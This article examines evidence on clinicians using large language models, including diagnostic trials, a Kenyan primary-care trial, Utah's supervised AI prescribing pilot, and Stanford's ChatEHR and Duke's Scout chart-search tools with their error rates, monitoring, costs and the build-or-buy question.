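Shah and his co-authors wanted tests to measure what a clinician and a model achieve together, which exam scores don't measure. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the first prominent trial of this, had discouraging results. It gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult written cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasons for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

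On these cases, adding a doctor to the model seems to have made the result worse. The researchers had refined their prompt carefully, while the physicians had no training in prompting, which may explain part of the gap. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the trial did not test these explanations. The cases were also neat summaries written by clinicians, so the model did not have to question a patient or decide what mattered.

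Results depend on the task. A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what to do for patients in five written cases, where there was often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Both trials used written cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

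In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a much larger trial with real patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It included 9,691 patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, worked with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care.

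Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could not settle whether the tool had a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

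Independent doctors judged that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This may reflect better care, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. The notes are therefore weaker evidence of better care than prescriptions are, and the trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in only 20%, and the experts thought that officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 72%. As in Goh's trial, much of what the model offered went unused. This strongly supports Shah's view that the combination is what needs testing, but so far there is less support for the hope that the combination will do better.

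### Loosening supervision in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that gives AI much more control over treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a system from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of skin products without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. This is similar to what Shah described in 2023, when he told Stanford Medicine that training a model is like training an intern, whose work a doctor checks before allowing them to work with minimal supervision.

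This is a reasonable way to limit harm while learning how a system behaves, but it involves few patients. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for drugs such as blood thinners. A physician's approval also shows only that a prescription looks reasonable. Someone would have to compare the system's patients with patients treated by doctors to find out whether their skin improves as much.

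### Who should run the tests?

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (JAMA, January 2024), Shah and co-authors from hospitals, universities and federal agencies proposed shared laboratories to test health AI, which could spare each hospital from doing all the testing itself. Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that large technology companies and medical centres could gain influence over how their own products and those of smaller competitors are tested. The federal government has not created the network, and in 2025 leaders of the US health department publicly distanced themselves from the Coalition for Health AI, the industry group that had taken up the idea. Individual hospitals therefore still have to do most of the testing.

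## What happened when hospitals built their own tools?

Stanford Health Care set up a test environment for language models in April 2023, before the JAMA paper appeared. In November 2023, Shah's team came up with ChatEHR, software that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary language. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe what followed in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. They cite the JAMA paper when they warn that hospitals can lose control over how clinicians use LLMs if they use commercial tools.

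### From SecureGPT to ChatEHR

Stanford began with SecureGPT, a website launched in January 2024 where staff could use LLMs with patient information inside the hospital's secure cloud. It eventually offered 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. But staff had to copy and paste from the patient's chart, which is impractical for a record that covers many years.

ChatEHR avoids this by working inside Epic, Stanford's EHR system. A clinician opens a tab in the patient's chart, chooses a period and the types of data to include, and types a question. The software then does the following:

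1. It collects the patient's notes, orders and results, including any from other hospitals. Stanford first tried using its reporting database, but that updates only once a night, so the team switched to a live connection.
2. It fits the record to a model's context window. If the record is too long, the software splits it into pieces, processes them in parallel and combines the answers. Some records run to 20 million tokens.
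3. It chooses a model according to the length of the text and sends the request through a gateway that the hospital runs. The gateway logs every exchange.
4. The model answers under instructions to use only the patient's record and to say when the record doesn't contain the answer.

Most answers arrive within 20 seconds, but those from large records can take 50. Much of the wait is spent assembling the record.

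The same platform runs what Stanford calls automations, each of which applies a fixed set of instructions to many patients. One checks which inpatients could move to a unit for less serious cases. According to the Shah Lab's web page *ChatEHR*, 40% of the platform's use comes through the chat interface and the rest through the programming interfaces that serve the automations.

Outside developers trained all of these models, and Stanford has no control over the training. It does control which data the models receive, which model does which job, how staff test the results and who may use the models. The JAMA paper had suggested that health systems train open models on their own records, whereas ChatEHR gives the record to a general-purpose model when someone uses it. Stanford can therefore switch easily when a better model comes out.

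### Review and monitoring

Stanford uses a FURM assessment to check whether its AI tools are fair, useful and reliable. Where appropriate, this includes an ethics review in which reviewers ask the people affected about benefits, risks and burdens. After launch, staff monitor whether the software runs properly, whether its output is accurate, and whether anything improves as a result.

Accuracy is easier to monitor for automations, because their task is fixed. Clinicians label a set of real cases, and the team retests the automation on them whenever a developer updates or withdraws a model. Two early pilots showed why each task needs its own test. Physicians could use two-thirds of the summaries a model wrote before ear, nose and throat clinic visits, but nurses could use only one-eighth of its end-of-shift summaries.

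With the chat interface, nobody knows in advance what clinicians will ask. The team sorted the clinicians' questions into 849 categories, and only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched a task in MedHELM, the group's own benchmark. Staff therefore also have to study logs of real conversations.

The third kind of monitoring matters because a correct answer may not change a patient's care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions that they gave feedback on, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed as suitable were then referred to inpatient hospice care. Internal medicine doctors in a program that helps manage surgical patients saw half of the candidates confirmed for it.

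Some automations seem to have had larger effects. Shah Lab reports that one cut the time for sorting referrals at a contact centre by 17.7% and shortened the backlog from five days to two, and that another reduced chart review for surgical infections by 40%. The lab gives no comparison groups, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of these gains.

### Use and errors

Stanford opened the chat interface to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on 9 September 2025. Within three months, 1,075 people had completed the training video. Shah and colleagues call all of them routine users, which is generous, since only about 100 people used the tool on a typical day. They also count 23,000 sessions over the three months, but this may be the number of individual answers. Elsewhere in the report, they define a session as a whole conversation and count 16,427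 conversations containing 23,633 answers over almost the same period.

By July 2026, ChatEHR had grown to more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions. This growth suggests that clinicians find it more helpful than Stanford's drafted replies to patients, most of which they left unused in 2023. It doesn't show whether patients are better off, though some individual cases are striking. One pathologist's team had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the cancer. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led to a definite answer.

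Summaries are among the most common requests. The team checked 719 of them with a second model, which compared each passage with the record. On average, a summary had 2.33 unsupported claims: 0.73 hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half had at most one unsupported claim. In a manual review during the pilot, the errors mostly involved the order of events, confused numbers, who had done what, or the overall plan of care.

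Shah told the health news site STAT that "nobody knows" whether these rates are high (Trang, 2026, *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*). To judge them, one would need to know how many errors clinicians make when they summarise the same charts, and how many of the model's errors could hurt someone. A wrong dose of a blood thinner is far more serious than a wrong date for an old vaccination.

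The checker makes mistakes too. Duke University's health system used a similar one on its own tool, Scout, and reviewed the results for five patients by hand. Duke's checker had flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of the 17 were supported. It missed no unsupported claims in this sample. If the same share of Stanford's flags were wrong, the true figure would be about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary. Five patients are far too few to rely on, and Duke used a different model as its judge, but Stanford's figure could easily be too high. The figure also doesn't count important facts that a summary leaves out.

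### Duke's trial

Duke went further than Stanford in testing whether its tool, Scout, saves time. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, recruited 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant worked through ten real patients' charts to complete a task such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting, using Scout for five and the EHR alone for the other five, in random order. Senior physicians then scored the work without knowing which method had been used.

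With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, a drop of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). Participants also reported less mental effort. Their work was more complete and about as accurate, though they thought they had performed slightly worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may feel more confident about information they have found themselves.

The trial provides much better evidence than a count of sessions. But it excluded participants who already knew the patients, and a doctor who has treated someone for years has less to look up. The physicians who scored the work had also designed the tasks and chosen the charts. The trial did not measure effects on patients.

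After a security review, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians' accounts on 9 July 2026. Users had to take a course of about 11 minutes. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that 1,768 people started using it in the first 29 days. Of the earlier users, 60% came back in the month after they started and 46% in the sixth month.

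A typical Scout request cost $1.51 when it searched a patient's whole history, compared with $0.13 when it covered the past 30 days. Duke replaced the "all time" option with a two-year window, although users can still enter earlier dates by hand. This change helped reduce the median cost per request from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August.

Clinicians can save their own instructions in Scout for reuse, and Duke demands more evidence as more people use them. For a group of up to about five users, a set of instructions must succeed more than 85% of the time on at least five patients. For a group of up to about 20, it must have at least 30 evaluated runs. Of 752 saved sets, only two had been approved for use across the whole health system. The checks have caught at least one dangerous fault. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary found that the model sometimes misread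 descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only someone familiar with how doctors write such notes would have noticed. Duke now forbids Scout from calculating doses.

Other hospitals have built similar tools. Penn Medicine's Chart Hero, which about 70 clinicians were testing in January 2026, links each fact in a summary to its source. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* reports more than 1,000 outputs in the first three months and says the team is still working out how much time the tool saves. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has an assistant called CHIPPER.

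Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a downloadable Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, on its own computers. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report that 1,028 people used it over five months. Saint-Luc has more control than Stanford because no supplier can withdraw the model, but like Stanford, it did not train the model it uses.

### What is ChatEHR worth?

Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR saves $6 million in its first year. STAT describes the figure as extra revenue, mostly from freeing beds sooner by identifying patients who can move elsewhere. The report's separate estimates support STAT's description.

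| Use | Stage | Estimated annual value |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to a unit at Sequoia Hospital | In use | $2.4–3.3 million in revenue, plus about $100,000 in staff time |
| Transfers to Stanford's community hospital | Under consideration | $2.3–3.2 million, almost all from freed beds |
| Finding patients suitable for hospice | Implementation | 6,570 staff hours, hard to convert to money |
| Chat interface | In use | $2.2 million in clinicians' time |

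The two transfer automations add up to between $4.7 million and $6.5 million, but Stanford was still only considering one of them, so the $6 million can't be counted as money the hospital has already saved. The value of the Sequoia automation also depends on how many of its 1,700 transfers a year would have happened anyway after staff reviewed the charts by hand.

The report's other transfer estimate is also inconsistent. It equates five extra beds a day with 5,220 to 7,330 bed-days a year, but five beds provide only 1,825. The numbers would be consistent if five patients are transferred each day and each would otherwise have stayed three or four days.

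The estimate for the chat interface is simpler. About 100 people use it each day and ask three questions each. If every answer saves ten minutes, that's 50 hours a day, and at $120 an hour for 365 days it comes to $2.19 million a year. But the ten minutes is an assumption. The result changes a great deal with other plausible inputs:

| Minutes saved per question | Days per year | Annual value |
|---|---|---|
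| 10 (Stanford's assumption) | 365 | $2.19 million |
| 10 | 250 (working days only) | $1.5 million |
| 3.6 (the saving per task in Duke's trial) | 365 | $0.8 million |
| 1 | 365 | $0.22 million |

Duke's figure is for a whole task, which might take several questions, so the saving per question could be even smaller. But Duke chose tasks that were short enough for a trial, and some real chart reviews take much longer. Some users aren't physicians, so $120 an hour is probably too high for them.

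Even one minute saved per question would be worth over ten times the roughly $20,000 a year that Stanford pays for the models, though it might not cover the salaries of the people who built and maintain the interface. The hospital also may not be able to use the time, because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, savings often come in fragments too short for other work. They also class time savings as "soft", because the hospital redirects the time instead of eliminating it. A doctor who gets home earlier still benefits, but that benefit won't appear in the hospital's accounts.

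### Should hospitals build or buy?

Shah thinks hospitals should build their own tools. Stanford already runs about 1,500 IT systems, and he told STAT that each new product brings bugs, updates and integration work, along with a company that wants Stanford's help to develop it. He wants hospitals to "take the steering wheel in our own hands" instead of following start-ups' commercial plans.

Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at Sutter Health, another California health system, was more cautious. She told STAT that building conversational search is "resource intensive" and needs constant maintenance, and she expected it to become a standard feature of EHR software. Epic said its patient summaries were used more than 16 million times a month and that it planned to release a chat feature within months.

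Shah replied that Stanford would share its "recipes" with other hospitals, just as it had taught other surgeons to transplant hearts. He also accepted that there would be no reason to build a tool if Epic's was good enough and cost nothing extra. But he doubted that Epic would ever write software for Stanford's particular needs, such as its rules for deciding which surgical patients an internal medicine doctor should help manage.

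Three full-time employees built the ChatEHR prototype in about four months and also maintain it, but they work in an IT department of 900 people and had help from clinicians, postdocs and students. The ChatEHR report has more than 50 authors and describes about 18 months of work that brought the entire department together. A small hospital might not have the staff to do the same. It would need people who can connect software to the EHR securely, label test cases and investigate errors, and it would have to keep paying them.

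Events since January have partly supported Beecy. In March 2026 Epic began testing a chat feature at Tampa General Hospital that lets doctors ask questions about a chart aloud, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). In August, Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to use a new Epic tool that draws on patients' records during outpatient visits, Hughes (2026) reports in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*. OpenAI has also entered the market, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a connection, announced in September, that lets clinicians access patients' records from ChatGPT for Healthcare. Even Stanford's children's hospital, which has its own chatbot, was starting to adopt OpenAI's health care product, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

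Epic has also begun to address Shah's point about local needs. Its Agent Factory lets hospitals create their own AI agents. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes Connectors, a feature that lets those agents work with other companies' software. A hospital could use these tools to write its own rules for surgical patients without building a platform. It would then depend on Epic's platform, which Shah wants to avoid, but many hospitals already depend on Epic. Epic had more than 42% of the American acute care hospital market in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

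Buying the basic chat feature looks sensible for most hospitals, provided they can inspect its errors. Stanford could measure its tool's error rate because it held the logs and records and could run its own checker. A hospital that buys a tool should ask for the same access in its contract.

### Did the paper influence other hospitals?

The paper-search site Paperguide lists 361 citations for *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine*. This count is only a rough guide because it is undated and doesn't come from a scholarly index. It suggests that many researchers have noticed the paper, but citations can't show whether a hospital changed its plans.

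The paper's clearest link is to Stanford's own work, but even there it is unclear which influenced the other. The same leaders wrote the paper and ran the hospital's technology, and their experiments began four months before publication. The paper may have described a strategy they had already chosen.

Evidence of Shah's influence is weaker elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues call ChatEHR the closest published equivalent to Scout and cite two of Stanford's reports on it, but not the JAMA paper. They trace Scout to two earlier projects at Duke. Penn's chief health information officer, Srinath Adusumalli, told STAT that his team built Chart Hero because the products then available gave only fixed summaries and the team did not want to wait for a better one. Hospitals had practical reasons to build these tools whether or not their staff had read Shah's argument.
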